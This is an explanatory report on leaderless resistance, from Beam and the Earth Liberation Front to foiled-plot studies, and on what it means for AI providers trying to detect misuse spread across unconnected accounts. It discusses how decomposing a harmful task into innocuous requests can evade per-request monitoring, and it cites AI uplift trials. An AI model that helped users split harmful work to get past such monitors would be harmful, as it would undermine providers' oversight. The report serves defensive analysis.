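# Detecting AI misuse spread across independent accounts: what leaderless resistance implies for AI providers

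## What is leaderless resistance, and why might it concern an AI provider?

Leaderless resistance is a strategy in which individuals or small groups, called cells, act for a shared cause without a commander or any contact between cells. The cells read the same texts, follow the same news and choose their own targets. White supremacists made the strategy famous in the 1980s and 1990s, and radical environmentalists then practised it with more success. Until recently it mostly interested police and scholars of terrorism. It may now also concern companies that run AI systems, because people who have never met can all question the same assistant, and the company may hold a record of what each of them asked.

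### From Amoss to Beam

The idea is usually traced to Ulius Louis Amoss, an American colonel who had served in the Office of Strategic Services, the US intelligence agency of the Second World War. In the early 1950s, Amoss was unhappy with how the CIA ran resistance groups in Soviet-controlled Eastern Europe. Soviet-bloc security services kept penetrating and breaking up the cells that had contact with American agents or émigré organisations. Amoss proposed spreading ideas instead of building organisations: "we do not need 'leaders'; we need leading ideas." His foundation's newsletter printed his essay on the proposal in 1962, after his death.

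Scholars differ on how much credit he deserves. Mareš (2020), in *Leaderless Resistance*, attributes the concept to him. Kaplan (1997), in *'Leaderless Resistance'*, traces the American practice to Joseph Tommasi, who led a neo-Nazi group called the National Socialist Liberation Front in the early 1970s. Nobody disputes that Louis Beam, a Ku Klux Klan member from Texas, made the term popular. He published an essay called "Leaderless Resistance" in a Klan newsletter in 1983 and republished it in 1992.

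Beam argued that a pyramid organization, with a leader at the top, officers in the middle and followers at the bottom, is dangerous for its own members. In the central passage, which the sociologist Paul Joosse reproduces in *Leaderless Resistance, Radical Environmentalism, and Asymmetrical Warfare* (2014), Beam wrote that electronic surveillance can expose the chain of command and that an informer can destroy everything below the level he has reached, and often much above it. If cells report to nobody, an informer inside one cell can betray only that cell.

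Cells that receive no orders need some other reason to work toward the same goals. Beam, writing in 1983, thought that people in one movement share an outlook and so tend to react to events in similar ways. Newspapers, leaflets and computers would keep everyone informed, and "No one need issue an order to anyone." Joosse finds this too simple, because any movement contains more disagreement than Beam allowed for, and cells that answer to nobody are free to drift away from the founder's beliefs. Joosse also judges that such attacks have been relatively rare on the far right, Beam's own side.

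### What counts as leaderless

In *Leaderless resistance today*, the computer-security researcher Simson Garfinkel (2003) required that the cells have no central coordination and no explicit communication with one another. He defined the term strictly because people had begun to use it for any secret organisation with cells. A hub-and-spoke group, in which half-independent cells still take direction from a leader, does not qualify. The definition rules out a "bidirectional" command link, but a public figure may still broadcast to everyone, cells included, as long as the cells have no channel back and no instruction goes to anyone in particular.

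Garfinkel's own counterexample was Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty, a campaign against a British animal-testing company. The campaign said it had no members and did not know who carried out illegal acts for its cause. But Garfinkel pointed out that someone controlled its websites and someone sent its mailing lists the time and place of each protest. He concluded that it was a clandestine organisation presenting itself as leaderless.

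Writers still apply the term too broadly. The Counter Extremism Project's *Fluid Structures* uses it for many European left-wing groups today, including a German network that attacked right-wing extremists between 2018 and 2020. But a former member testified that a few key people planned those attacks and invited others to join. By Garfinkel's test, that makes the network a loose organisation with leaders.

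Scholars also disagree about whether a cell must know the doctrine to count as leaderless resistance. Kaplan hesitated to count Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, partly because he could not establish that McVeigh knew of Beam's call. Garfinkel dropped that requirement and looked only at structure. His approach is more useful for detecting such activity, since people can act separately toward the same goal without having read about the strategy.

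### How strangers come to share an agenda

In Garfinkel's account, published tracts set out objectives, demands and classes of target, and attacks then add to this agenda by example. When one person burns vehicles at an SUV dealership, others learn that such dealerships are a possible target. Reporters cover some actions widely and ignore others, so sympathisers copy the ones that made an impression, a few spectacular ones draw in new people, and failures are forgotten. Garfinkel calls this process a positive feedback marketplace.

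The cells influence one another only through material that anyone can read. A cell acts, the press reports it, and a stranger in another state reads the report. No message passes between cells, so a map of contacts is of little use to an investigator. An author who names broad categories of target but takes no part in any attack can serve as a kind of leader, and Garfinkel suspected that Beam wanted that role.

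### The Earth Liberation Front

The Earth Liberation Front, or ELF, is the standard example of leaderless resistance. By its own account, it began in Britain in 1992, when members of the environmental group Earth First! objected to giving up illegal tactics. Actions in the United States followed later that decade. Its website described cells of one to several people that were anonymous to the public and to each other, with no membership or central leadership.

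The ELF had three published guidelines instead of orders. Participants had to inflict economic damage on those who profit from destroying the natural environment, educate the public, and take all necessary precautions against harming any animal, human or otherwise. Anyone who followed the guidelines could claim an action in the ELF's name.

From 1997, Craig Rosebraugh and Leslie James Pickering, two activists in Oregon, publicized the ELF's claims through a press office, passing the anonymous statements they received to journalists. They insisted that they only published the statements and had no part in the acts. The claimed actions included fires at the Vail ski resort in Colorado in October 1998, which did $12 million of damage, and the destruction of several vehicles at a Pennsylvania dealership in January 2003. Garfinkel attributes much of the ELF's success to its press officers, because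 their publicity gave each event a far larger audience.

Because anyone can use the ELF name, the record is hard to interpret. A fire claimed in that name may have been set by a sympathiser, or by an owner who wanted the insurance money. But some cases fit the theory of leaderless resistance well. The arsonists on Long Island, New York, for example, appear to have been teenagers who had read press accounts and visited the ELF website.

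Others do not fit at all. In January 2006 the FBI (2006) announced an indictment of eleven people over 17 attacks, including the Vail fire, in the name of the ELF and its sister movement, the Animal Liberation Front (ALF). The defendants belonged to a group known as "The Family", whose members knew one another. The U.S. Department of Justice's 2018 press release *Oregon Domestic Terrorism Suspect in Custody After 12 Years on the Run* links The Family to more than 40 criminal acts between 1995 and 2001, from vandalism to arson. START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, gives a narrower count of 20 attacks in *Law Enforcement Efforts to Counter Violent Extremism* (2012).

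Wider figures show the same pattern. In *An Overview of Bombing and Arson Attacks by Environmental and Animal Rights Extremists*, Chermak, Freilich and colleagues (2013) counted 239 arsons and bombings by the two movements in the United States between 1995 and 2010, and attributed 55% of them to the ELF. Only about a third of the ELF incidents were isolated. The rest were part of a spree or otherwise linked to other attacks, often because one small cell carried out several of them. Courts convicted 59 people, seven of whom account for 65 of the 147 pairings of offender and offence in the data. Lone actors account for about 5% of the pairings.

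These numbers probably undercount people who acted alone. Police made an arrest in only about 34% of the incidents, and a person who acts once, alone, and tells nobody leaves much less evidence than a group of friends who have set a dozen fires. Still, friends working together carried out a good part of the damage, even though the ELF's published design was leaderless, which shows that a movement's practice can differ widely from its description of itself.

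### A strategy of the weak

Garfinkel did not think leaderless resistance could achieve political change. He called its adoption "an admission of failure", a last resort for movements that lack broad support and fear informers. Politics requires organisation and decisions, which separate cells cannot supply. They also cannot negotiate, and have no way to stop once they have won. *Leaderless Resistance*, from ASIS International, an association of security professionals, makes the related point that effective counterterrorism forced extremists into this model.

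Joosse also sees a strength in leaderless resistance, which is that people can act without first settling their disagreements. Earth First! spent much of its energy on internal quarrels, and one participant recalled a meeting with 23 proposals under discussion at once. The ELF asked its followers to agree only on the need to stop the destruction of nature, so people who could never have worked together in one organization could all act under its name.

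Under either view, potential targets still have reason to worry. A movement's followers can burn down buildings even if it fails politically, and its texts stay online after they lose interest. Garfinkel expected that a movement like the ELF might at some point have no members at all, until one or two people found the old writings and revived it.

### What an AI provider sees

An AI provider is a company that runs an AI model and lets others use it, either through a chat application or through an interface for other software. The provider typically has a record of each account's sign-up date and email address or phone number. It keeps what users type or upload, and the model's answers, for as long as its retention rules allow. It also has billing details for paying users and network data for each connection, such as the internet address it came from, the time, and some information about the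 device or browser.

An AI provider has little record of which users know each other, because they mostly talk to the assistant. A social network, by contrast, records who follows whom and who writes to whom. The provider also does not see what users do after a conversation ends, or what they ask a competitor's model. Where another company has built its own product on the model, the provider may see that company's account but know little about the people using the product.

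Suppose three strangers in three cities read about an attack on a car dealership and separately decide to do something similar. One asks an assistant to summarise the news reports, another asks for a local dealer's opening hours, and the third asks for help wording an angry public statement. Thousands of people with no bad intentions make requests like these. The three strangers belong to one campaign, in the sense that their activity serves one harmful goal, but they do not know it, and only a resemblance between their requests connects them in the provider's records. Even that resemblance may be faint, because their messages need not sound alike if Joosse is right that a leaderless cause attracts people of very different convictions.

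### One person with many accounts, or many people

Leaderless resistance is easily confused with the more familiar problem of a many-account operator, which is one person or organisation that controls many accounts and makes them look like separate users. The operator might be a fraud ring or a propaganda office. Because the accounts really are connected, an investigator can hope to link them through a reused payment card, a shared device, or matching hours of activity. Once the provider has shown that one operator runs forty accounts, it can close all forty for misuse found on only a few.

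With independent cells, the users are real people with their own names, payment cards and devices, and there is no hidden connection between them to uncover. The provider would have to work out whether strangers share a goal and whether that goal is harmful, and proof against one user would not count as proof against another. It is also unclear whether people who never communicate could complete a task that needs several people.

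Groups like The Family fall between these two cases. Their members are separate people who plan together somewhere the provider cannot see, and if they used an assistant, they would have separate accounts. In the provider's records, they might look much like independent cells. The police have a better chance of telling such a group from independent cells, because its members know each other and can testify about each other.

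This report is about independent cells, but most of the evidence concerns many-account operators. This is partly because a provider that uncovers an operator has a definite case to report, and a researcher can imitate one by running many accounts. It is much harder to simulate a set of strangers who share a purpose but have never been in contact, and no published experiment appears to have tested truly independent cells. Whether a finding about operators applies to such cells depends on the detection method. Matching payment cards, devices or timing won't link real strangers, but some findings based on the content of requests may still hold.

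## Can a harmful project be divided among people who never communicate?

Decomposition means dividing a harmful task into parts that each look harmless. It worries AI providers because a monitor that checks one request at a time may let every part through. But the parts do no harm until somebody puts them together. A single user who splits up a task can do this because he receives all the answers, and experiments on decomposition usually include an organiser who collects them. Independent cells have no way to pass on their parts, so they have nobody to assemble the parts.

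### Ten parts and nobody to join them

Suppose a project has ten necessary parts, and each cell picks one at random and completes it. The first cell always adds something new. Later cells increasingly repeat what others have done, and once nine parts exist, only one cell in ten picks the missing one. The average number of cells it takes to cover every part is

10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/10) ≈ 29.

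Twenty-nine cells have about a 59% chance of covering all ten parts, and it takes 51 cells to raise that chance to 95%. Ten cells would cover the ten parts without overlap only about once in 2,750 tries.

Real cells would probably do worse, since the calculation assumes that every part is equally popular and every cell succeeds. If half the cells fail at the part they choose, the average number of cells needed doubles to about 59. If one part is so difficult or dull that only one cell in a hundred attempts it, that part alone takes 100 cells on average.

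Even then, each person has only a tenth of the project and does not know who has the rest, or that the rest exists. A two-part project needs only three cells on average to cover both parts, but two strangers who each have half the plan still cannot combine the halves.

A leaderless movement can avoid the need for direct coordination if each cell carries out a complete act of its own, or if cells publish results that strangers can build on. A hidden organiser can also coordinate the cells, but then they are not independent.

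### Complete acts that add up

The ELF relied mainly on self-contained acts. Garfinkel observed that none of its actions required more than one or two people and thought this explained why it appeared to have no internal communications. He was writing in 2003, before prosecutors charged The Family, whose members did know one another.

The harm from separate acts can still be large. Garfinkel cites an FBI estimate of about 600 criminal acts by the ELF and ALF since 1996 that caused more than $42 million in damage. But more than a quarter of that damage came from the Vail fire, which prosecutors attributed to The Family.

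If one cell does all ten parts of a project and asks an AI model for help with each, all ten appear in one account's history. The provider can look for the combination there without comparing it to other accounts. This follows from the definitions, not from an experiment, and it has exceptions. The cell may do some of the work offline, or use several AI services, so that no provider sees every part. Some acts are so simple that the cell needs little help, so its account may contain nothing worth noticing.

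Security analyst Scott Stewart writes in *'Leaderless Resistance'*, an article for ASIS International, that lone attackers or small cells have carried out nearly every successful terrorist attack in the United States since September 11, 2001. They typically carried out simple attacks, using readily available weapons against poorly protected targets.

### Publishing for strangers

Garfinkel pointed out that cells can publish material anonymously on the web, where other cells will find it through well-known sites or search engines. Extremist movements have long written manuals for people they will never meet. Stewart notes that the Boston Marathon bombers followed instructions from an al-Qaeda magazine. A more recent example is the Terrorgram Collective, a network on the messaging service Telegram. Granger's *Crowdsourced Political Violence* treats it as an online form of leaderless resistance,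 although at least its publishers had leaders. The US State Department designated the collective and three of its leaders as terrorists in January 2025.

People also share material produced with AI. *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms* (Neves, 2026) describes "sovereign citizens", who deny the authority of their government, exchanging prompts and links to chatbot conversations on X and Telegram. Some split the cost of a ChatGPT subscription. They are not independent cells because they communicate with each other, but a stranger could open the same links without contacting anyone.

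A manual is useful to strangers because it is already complete. If ten people each posted a tenth of a project, a reader would have to find the pieces, recognise that they belong together and make them fit. If he asked an AI model for help combining them, the combination would appear in his account. Investigators as well as sympathisers could also see the published pieces outside the AI service.

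Stigmergy is coordination through traces left in a shared environment. The zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the term in 1959 to explain how termites build a nest without a plan, each responding to the mud that others have already put down. Press coverage of attacks works in a similar way for leaderless movements, except that it describes finished acts. It can inspire someone to copy an attack, but unlike a half-built nest, it doesn't show which parts of a larger project are still missing.

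Roberts and Goldstone (2011), in *Adaptive Group Coordination and Role Differentiation*, tested how well people coordinate when they can't communicate but do get feedback on their combined result. Each member of a group submitted a number, and the group tried to make the numbers add up to a randomly chosen target. After each attempt, members received feedback on the group's result and adjusted their numbers until they reached the target. Every group improved with practice. So people can make complementary contributions without talking, but these groups depended on repeated feedback. Cells working secretly on parts of a project would get none unless somebody published a running account of progress.

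### A hidden organiser

An organiser can easily solve the assembly problem by handing out the parts, collecting the results and joining them, but this ends the cells' independence. He could in principle hand out the parts by broadcast, which Garfinkel's definition allows. He cannot collect the results that way, because they have to travel from the cells to him. The cells must either send them privately, through the channel that the definition excludes, or post them in public, where other people can read them too.

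A private channel helps investigators. Garfinkel wrote that links between terrorists "can only be found if they actually exist", and an organiser creates such links. Cells that send him files or receive money from him leave evidence that people with no contact do not, though much of it will lie outside the AI provider's records.

### Would like-minded strangers choose alike?

Beam's claim that people in one movement will react alike resembles an idea in the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Schelling asked students where and when they would meet a stranger in New York City if they could not communicate beforehand. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. Schelling called such an answer a focal point, an option that stands out enough for each person to expect the other to choose it.

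Later experiments show that focal points are less reliable than this example suggests. Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024), in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, gave students three cards and paid them $5 if they picked the same card as an unseen partner. When the cards named two obscure American presidents, James Buchanan and Franklin Pierce, and the Chinese city of Tianjin, 64% chose the city. When the cards named Abraham Lincoln, George Washington and Shanghai, the students split almost evenly among the three, so they matched no more often than chance. Yet when the experimenters asked another group to find the card that differed from the others, 92% picked Shanghai. The students could see the odd one out, but the famous names distracted them from using it to coordinate.

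People who want different things also find it harder to coordinate without communicating. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008), Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich found that people often coordinated on a prominent label when every option paid both players equally. Even a tiny difference in payoffs between the players made the labels much less effective.

Both conditions seem likely in a real movement, because it has many prominent enemies and its followers differ in which they hate most and which they can reach. Students playing for $5 are a poor model of committed extremists, who have read the same texts and may have a shorter list of targets in mind. But the experiments weaken Beam's claim even for people who are trying to match each other's choices, and they fit Joosse's point that Beam underestimated disagreement within a movement.

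However, cells that each carry out a complete act do not need to make matching choices. Two arsonists who choose different dealerships both serve the cause. They need only a shared general direction, which published tracts can supply.

To divide a project, each cell must do a different part, whereas a focal point leads them all to the same choice. If Beam were right that all the cells would react alike, 29 of them might produce 29 copies of the same part. A published list of parts would help a little, but cells still wouldn't know which parts others had taken. Cells could find out from a sign-up sheet, but they would then be communicating through it.

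### What a small cell can do alone

If strangers cannot pool their work, a project is limited to what one cell can do. Historically, that limit has been severe. Stewart notes that a lone attacker or small cell must finance, plan and carry out an attack without outside help, and that many lack the skills. Each extra step also gives someone a chance to notice them. Seeking help is risky too. In several American bomb plots, the would-be attackers asked outsiders for weapons or explosives and were caught in government stings.

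The limit is clearest for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which need specialists. Ackerman and Pinson (2014), in *An Army of One*, found that lone actors and autonomous cells had made cruder, smaller and less frequent attempts with such weapons than formal terrorist organisations had, and tended to fit their ambitions to their abilities. START's summary of related research, *CBRN terrorism by non-state actors*, covers 458 events between 1990 and 2011. Lone actors or unaffiliated cells made up 14% of the perpetrators. Of their events, 51% led to an actual attack, compared with 42% for formal organisations, which may be because modest plans are easier to carry out.

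### Does AI supply the missing specialists?

An AI model can answer questions that a cell once had to ask an expert. The cell then avoids the risk that the expert might be an undercover officer, but it leaves a record with the provider. How much the model makes up for missing skills depends on the kind of work.

Most of the careful research concerns biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, they worked on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. A random group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off. The other 76 had only the internet. The researchers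 blocked email and messaging and gave no technical instruction, so each participant worked much as a one-person cell would.

Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, the study's main measure, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was not significant. AI may have helped with individual steps. For example, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a gap that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of 22 monitored steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned beforehand and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

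So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The work was also easier than a real project would be, because the researchers provided an equipped laboratory and materials and split the workflow into separate tasks that participants never had to combine. Even the nine people who completed the core tasks had not shown that they could carry out a whole project by themselves.

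One of the trial's senior authors, writing for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), calls the result a snapshot of mid-2025. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. He also suggests that such trials may understate what AI can do in the real world, because participants may be slow to learn how to use it well. In this trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though photographs might have helped them troubleshoot.

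Results are very different for work done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to AI models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and novices with access beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. The models often did better alone than with a novice's help. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on tasks that combine biology and software, leading models matched or exceeded human experts. One also wrote and ran instructions that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* similarly argues that agents can now carry out some specialist design workflows that earlier models could only explain.

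The same change has occurred outside the laboratory, in online crime. Neves describes a small group of relatively unskilled hackers who used Claude and ChatGPT to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government records. The theft became public in February 2026. Criminals also sell ready-made tools to people who cannot build their own. Buying one gives a cell a specialist's skill but also links it to the seller.

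There is little other evidence on physical work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two smaller laboratory trials from 2025, with eight and ten participants. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes another small trial, but it tested only written plans and its result was not statistically significant. (The Beam model's name is unrelated to Louis Beam.) Reflection's laboratory trials of more capable models are at an early stage. So the trial by Hong and colleagues remains the best guide to what novices can do in a laboratory, although the models it used are more than a year old.

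Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, conclude from this literature that AI mainly gives lone actors information and help with troubleshooting, but that their lack of expertise and the difficulty of physical work still hold them back. They also cite an analysis according to which the importance of hands-on skill is overstated. They think organised groups can turn the same information into a working operation by pooling skills and equipment. Independent cells cannot pool anything, so AI can help them only individually.

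On present evidence, AI has greatly weakened the specialist limit for computer work, but its effect on the limit for laboratory work is uncertain. If models keep improving, cells will have less reason to divide a project, because one person with an AI assistant could do more of it. Much of that person's work would then pass through a single account, unless he used several services or ran a model on his own computer. Getting physical materials and equipment would still be an obstacle, and suppliers can restrict access to them even if no one has identified the cell.

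## How have investigators found cells that have no contact with one another?

Police often break up a secret organisation by arresting one member, finding out whom he met, phoned or paid, and moving on to those people. Network analysis formalises this method. An analyst draws a graph of people and their contacts, then looks for well-connected members whose arrest would split the network, and for members nobody had noticed. Garfinkel describes how the French colonel Yves Godard used network analysis to end the Algerian insurgents' bombing campaign between 1955 and 1957, although he relied partly on informants and torture to map the network. The British security service MI5 and the Irish Republican Army later used a similar technique against each other.

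This method fails against independent cells because investigators have no links to draw between them. An ordinary terrorist organisation creates contacts whenever it moves money, trains recruits, gives orders or hands out supplies. Garfinkel points out that many of these contacts maintain the organisation and have little to do with any particular attack. A leaderless cause has no organisation to maintain, so it doesn't need those contacts. Its followers may also act only once, which gives investigators little chance to connect a person with a second attack.

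Later data support that last point. *The Mobilization Puzzle* (Jensen, Doody and colleagues, 2023) introduced PIRUS-Plots, a dataset of 1,433 ideologically motivated crimes in the United States between 1990 and 2021. Just over 1,550 people took part, and 1,052 of them appear in the data only once. Some presumably could not take part in another crime because they were in prison or dead.

Investigators could instead list everyone who has read a movement's texts. Garfinkel thought this would fail too, even if it were legal. He gave the example of an online pamphlet that calls nonviolence a dead end for radical movements. A future terrorist might download it, but so might a journalist, a student writing a paper or a search engine's indexing program, and the download record would not show why each had downloaded it. He thought the same was true of the ELF's arson handbook.

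### How plots came to light

Police nevertheless stop many lone attackers and small cells in time. *The Plots that Failed* (Dahl, 2011) found that most foiled plots fail because the authorities obtain very precise information about a plot and the people behind it, usually through ordinary domestic police and security work. Dahl argued that the usual explanation, in which an analyst connects faint clues, is mostly wrong.

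*Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2011) counted where such information came from. The researchers collected 86 plots against American targets between 1999 and 2009 from press reports, court records and public databases. All were meant to cause casualties or destroy critical infrastructure. Eighteen reached execution, and the authorities foiled the other 68. The first clue came from federal law enforcement in 20 of the foiled plots, state or local police in 15 and members of the public in 20, together 81%. Intelligence work supplied the first clue in only 13, though the researchers think the real number is higher because some cases never become public.

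In 29 of the 68 foiled plots, the first clue was a report of a specific plot. Members of the public made twelve of these reports. In another twelve cases, the plotter had asked an informant or undercover agent to take part. Ten cases began with reports of suspicious behaviour. Only one of those ten involved someone apparently scouting a target, which surprised the researchers because such scouting had received so much attention. Police discovered nearly one plot in five while investigating a seemingly ordinary crime.

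Those clues come from plots by both individuals and groups, but lone plotters were harder to stop. Strom and colleagues attributed 35 of the 86 plots to single individuals. Nearly 30% of these reached execution, compared with 16% of group plots. The authorities still stopped about seven in ten of the lone plotters in the sample.

The PIRUS-Plots data, which also come from public sources, suggest that this is because lone actors did less that other people could notice. Jensen and colleagues found that lone actors were less likely than co-conspirators to carry out any of the preparatory behaviours they tracked, such as acquiring materials or watching a target. The widest gap was in recruitment, which lone actors attempted in only 16% of their incidents. Lone actors' share of the crimes in the data rose from 37.7% in 1990–2000 to 71% in 2011–2021.

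In the latest decade of the data, lone actors were responsible for 72.4% of mass-casualty crimes, including plots as well as attacks. Over the whole period, police first learned of about a third of the foiled mass-casualty plots from members of the community who had seen or overheard something. They learned of nearly a quarter from informants and undercover agents, and almost 10% from family and friends. Police surveillance exposed very few plots of any type.

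*How are terrorist attacks averted?*, a February 2020 study by Norway's Police Security Service (PST), covers 91 Islamist and far-right plots that authorities foiled in 13 Western countries between 2012 and 2019. PST could look at cases that the press never covered, and the terrorism scholar Thomas Hegghammer regards the study as the first of its kind to rely on classified data. Intelligence and security services uncovered 43% of the plots, police 28%, private citizens 18%, and public or private institutions 11%.

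The intelligence share is more than twice the 19% in Strom's sample. Secret files probably explain part of the difference, but the studies also cover different years and distinguish police work from intelligence work in different ways. In 45% of PST's cases, the first sign was something the plotter did online, such as describing the plan openly on Facebook. In another 23%, it was a tip from a third party, such as an emergency room reporting suspicious injuries or a seller reporting unusual purchases. PST does not separate lone plotters from groups.

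### What lone actors told other people

Many of these discoveries depended on leakage, which is when an attacker reveals beliefs, intent or plans to other people before the attack. Researchers have measured leakage in several sets of lone-actor cases, which include both completed and foiled attacks.

The best-known figures come from Gill, Horgan and Deckert (2014), who studied 119 people who had carried out or planned lone-actor terrorism. *An exploratory analysis of leakage warning behavior in lone-actor terrorists* (Rose and Morrison, 2021) reports their finding that in 64% of cases, family or friends knew that the person intended to engage in terrorism.

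In *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation*, Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues (2018) studied 55 lone actors in Europe and North America up to 2015. They recorded 198 variables for each, mostly from public sources, and also used police files for five Dutch cases. A consortium led by RUSI, a British security think tank, built a third database from public sources. *Analysing the Processes of Lone-Actor Terrorism* (Ellis, Pantucci and colleagues, 2016) describes its 98 plots and 120 perpetrators in 30 European countries between 2000 and 2014. Individuals were behind 79 of the plots, and pairs or trios were behind the other 19.

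| What other people learned beforehand | Gill, Horgan and Deckert (119 people) | Schuurman and colleagues (55 people) | Ellis and colleagues (120 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme beliefs | 79% | 86% | 46% (any leakage at all) |
| An intention to act | 64% (family or friends) | about 33% (attack unspecified) | about 30% (intention or details) |
| Details of the plan | 58% | 26% (specific intentions) | about 10% |

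The rows are only roughly comparable because each team defined its categories differently. The first two samples also overlap, since Schuurman and colleagues took 43 of their 55 cases from the earlier 119, choosing those with the most information about planning and preparation. Researchers can count more leakage when journalists and courts have found out more about an attacker. This may explain why the RUSI figure, which includes thinly reported cases and so may omit some leakage, is so much lower. The higher figures may come from unusually well-documented people.

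PST compares the Gill figure with the 10% of its own cases in which a tip from family or friends was the first indicator, and infers that many relatives know of a plot and stay silent. That is plausible, but the difference between the two figures does not measure how many stayed silent. The Gill sample includes completed attacks, whereas PST counted only foiled ones, and PST's 10% excludes warnings from relatives that came after another indicator.

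Who hears a disclosure depends on what it contains and on the attacker's ideology. Rose and Morrison studied court records of 31 Americans inspired by Islamic State (ISIS). These Americans usually expressed support for the cause online and in writing, where anyone might see it. They more often revealed intentions and specific plans in speech, to people they took for fellow sympathisers. In the RUSI data, 45% of the leakage by religiously inspired perpetrators reached friends or family, compared with 18% for right-wing perpetrators. Of the leakage by right-wing perpetrators, 41% was online. An AI provider would see none of this unless the person also confided in its chatbot.

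Lone actors were careless in other ways. Only 26% of those studied by Schuurman and colleagues took steps to keep their plots secret. Almost half had contact with the authorities while planning or preparing, often over something unrelated, and 27% were already under suspicion of involvement in terrorism. Leakage typically began months or years before the attack. But the researchers warn that the few who kept quiet and took precautions, such as the Norwegian mass murderer Anders Breivik, were among the most dangerous.

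### How alone were they?

Most of these lone actors had social ties to other radicals, but most had never belonged to a radical or extremist group. Schuurman and colleagues found that 62% had contact with people who were clearly radical, extremist or terrorist, and that 31% had at some point belonged to or taken part in a radical or extremist group. Similarly, 67% of the perpetrators in the RUSI database had never been active in an extremist group.

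Other people helped 16% of the 55 with planning and 29% with preparation, for example by advising on targets or weapons. But outsiders pressed or guided the person to attack in only two cases.

Social ties of this kind do not necessarily make someone part of an organisation, since a radical friend who plans no attack is not another cell. The friend may still lead police to this cell, either because he reports what he heard or because an informant moves in the same circles. But his information is unlikely to lead them to a stranger in another city who is planning a separate attack for the same cause.

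### Operation Backfire

The main US investigation of the Earth Liberation Front shows how much easier the work becomes when the attackers know each other. Strom and colleagues left small-scale property attacks out of their sample of 86, but they identified more than 135 by animal-rights and environmental groups, none of which the authorities had foiled. Investigators had to work backwards from the burnt buildings.

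In 2004 the FBI merged several arson investigations in the Pacific Northwest into one, which it called Operation Backfire. The breakthrough came when Jacob Ferguson, a former member of The Family, agreed to cooperate and wore a hidden recorder while he visited former associates and talked with them about old fires. The first arrests followed in December 2005, and some of the people arrested then gave evidence against others. The January 2006 indictment came more than seven years after the Vail fire.

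As an informer, Ferguson could expose far more than his own cell, the limit Beam had promised, because The Family was a network whose contacts he could follow. He would have been of no use against the teenage arsonists on Long Island, who had apparently only read about the movement.

Jensen and colleagues found that police used informants or undercover agents to foil more than 40% of the property plots they stopped. An informant can join a group or befriend a lone plotter who is looking for help, but cannot easily approach someone who neither seeks company nor mentions the plan.

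### Have the warning signs changed?

The longest trend in the data is towards more talk and less preparation. According to Jensen and colleagues, the share of plots in which somebody expressed or implied a threat beforehand rose by more than 20% between 2001–2010 and 2011–2021. They attribute the rise to social media, where strangers can see a threat and may be more willing than a friend to report it, and to the growing use of informants, who were present in 23.4% of cases in the earlier decade and nearly 40% in the later one. Some of the increase may therefore come from better detection of threats.

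Meanwhile, plotters moved from explosives to firearms and from guarded sites to public places, so they had less to acquire and research. In the latest decade, 90% of plots ended in an attack or arrest less than a year after the plotters chose a target. Extremist propaganda has encouraged the shift. Ellis and Pantucci (2016) note in *Lone-Actor Terrorism* that Islamic State urged followers to carry out simple attacks with little discussion beforehand.

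A more recent concern is the attacker with no clear cause. *Pathological fixation on shared beliefs* discusses the 2024 attack in Southport, England, in which a teenager killed three girls at a dance class. He had a history of violence and alarming behaviour online, and the government's prevention programmes had received three referrals about him. Afterwards, Prime Minister Keir Starmer warned of loners "fixated on violence for its own sake". The warning signs in this case showed an interest in violence rather than loyalty to a movement. A search for people who share an ideology could miss such a person. He would also fall outside leaderless resistance, which requires a shared cause.

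Recent work has also questioned how much leakage reveals about danger. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, on the 2018 shooting in Pittsburgh, summarises research on TRAP-18, a checklist of 18 signs that professionals use to assess possible terrorists. In several studies, four of these signs have distinguished attackers from other people of concern: planning or preparing an attack, identifying with earlier attackers or seeing oneself as a warrior, a burst of activity, and a belief that violence is the last resort. Leakage is very common among attackers, but it is not one of the four, probably because people who never attack also leak.

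The findings are inconsistent, though. *Beyond binary* describes a study of sovereign citizens in which leakage was associated with more violent crime and bursts of activity with less. The PIRUS-Plots data end in 2021, before chatbots were in wide use, so they cannot show whether people now tell a chatbot what they once told a friend.

### How far to trust these figures

Foiled plots are not a random sample of all plots, because police find the plotters who talk or make mistakes, while someone who quietly gives up leaves no record. *An evaluation of completed and averted school shootings* suggests how large the distortion could be. In its sample of 165 cases, the odds that a shooting had been completed were about 84% lower where the perpetrator had leaked their plans, after allowing for age, motive and accomplices. School shooters are not terrorists, but the same selection probably occurs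 with terrorist plots, and a study of foiled plots alone would make leakage look more common than it is.

Selection of this kind cannot explain all the leakage in the lone-actor studies. Of Schuurman's 55 people, about 41 carried out an attack, and the authorities arrested the other 14 first. About 47 of the 55 had revealed their extreme convictions. Even if those 47 included all 14 who were arrested, the other 33 were attackers, which is about 80% of those who attacked. But selection could in principle explain all the leakage of specific plans, because about 14 people revealed those, and they could be the same 14 who were arrested.

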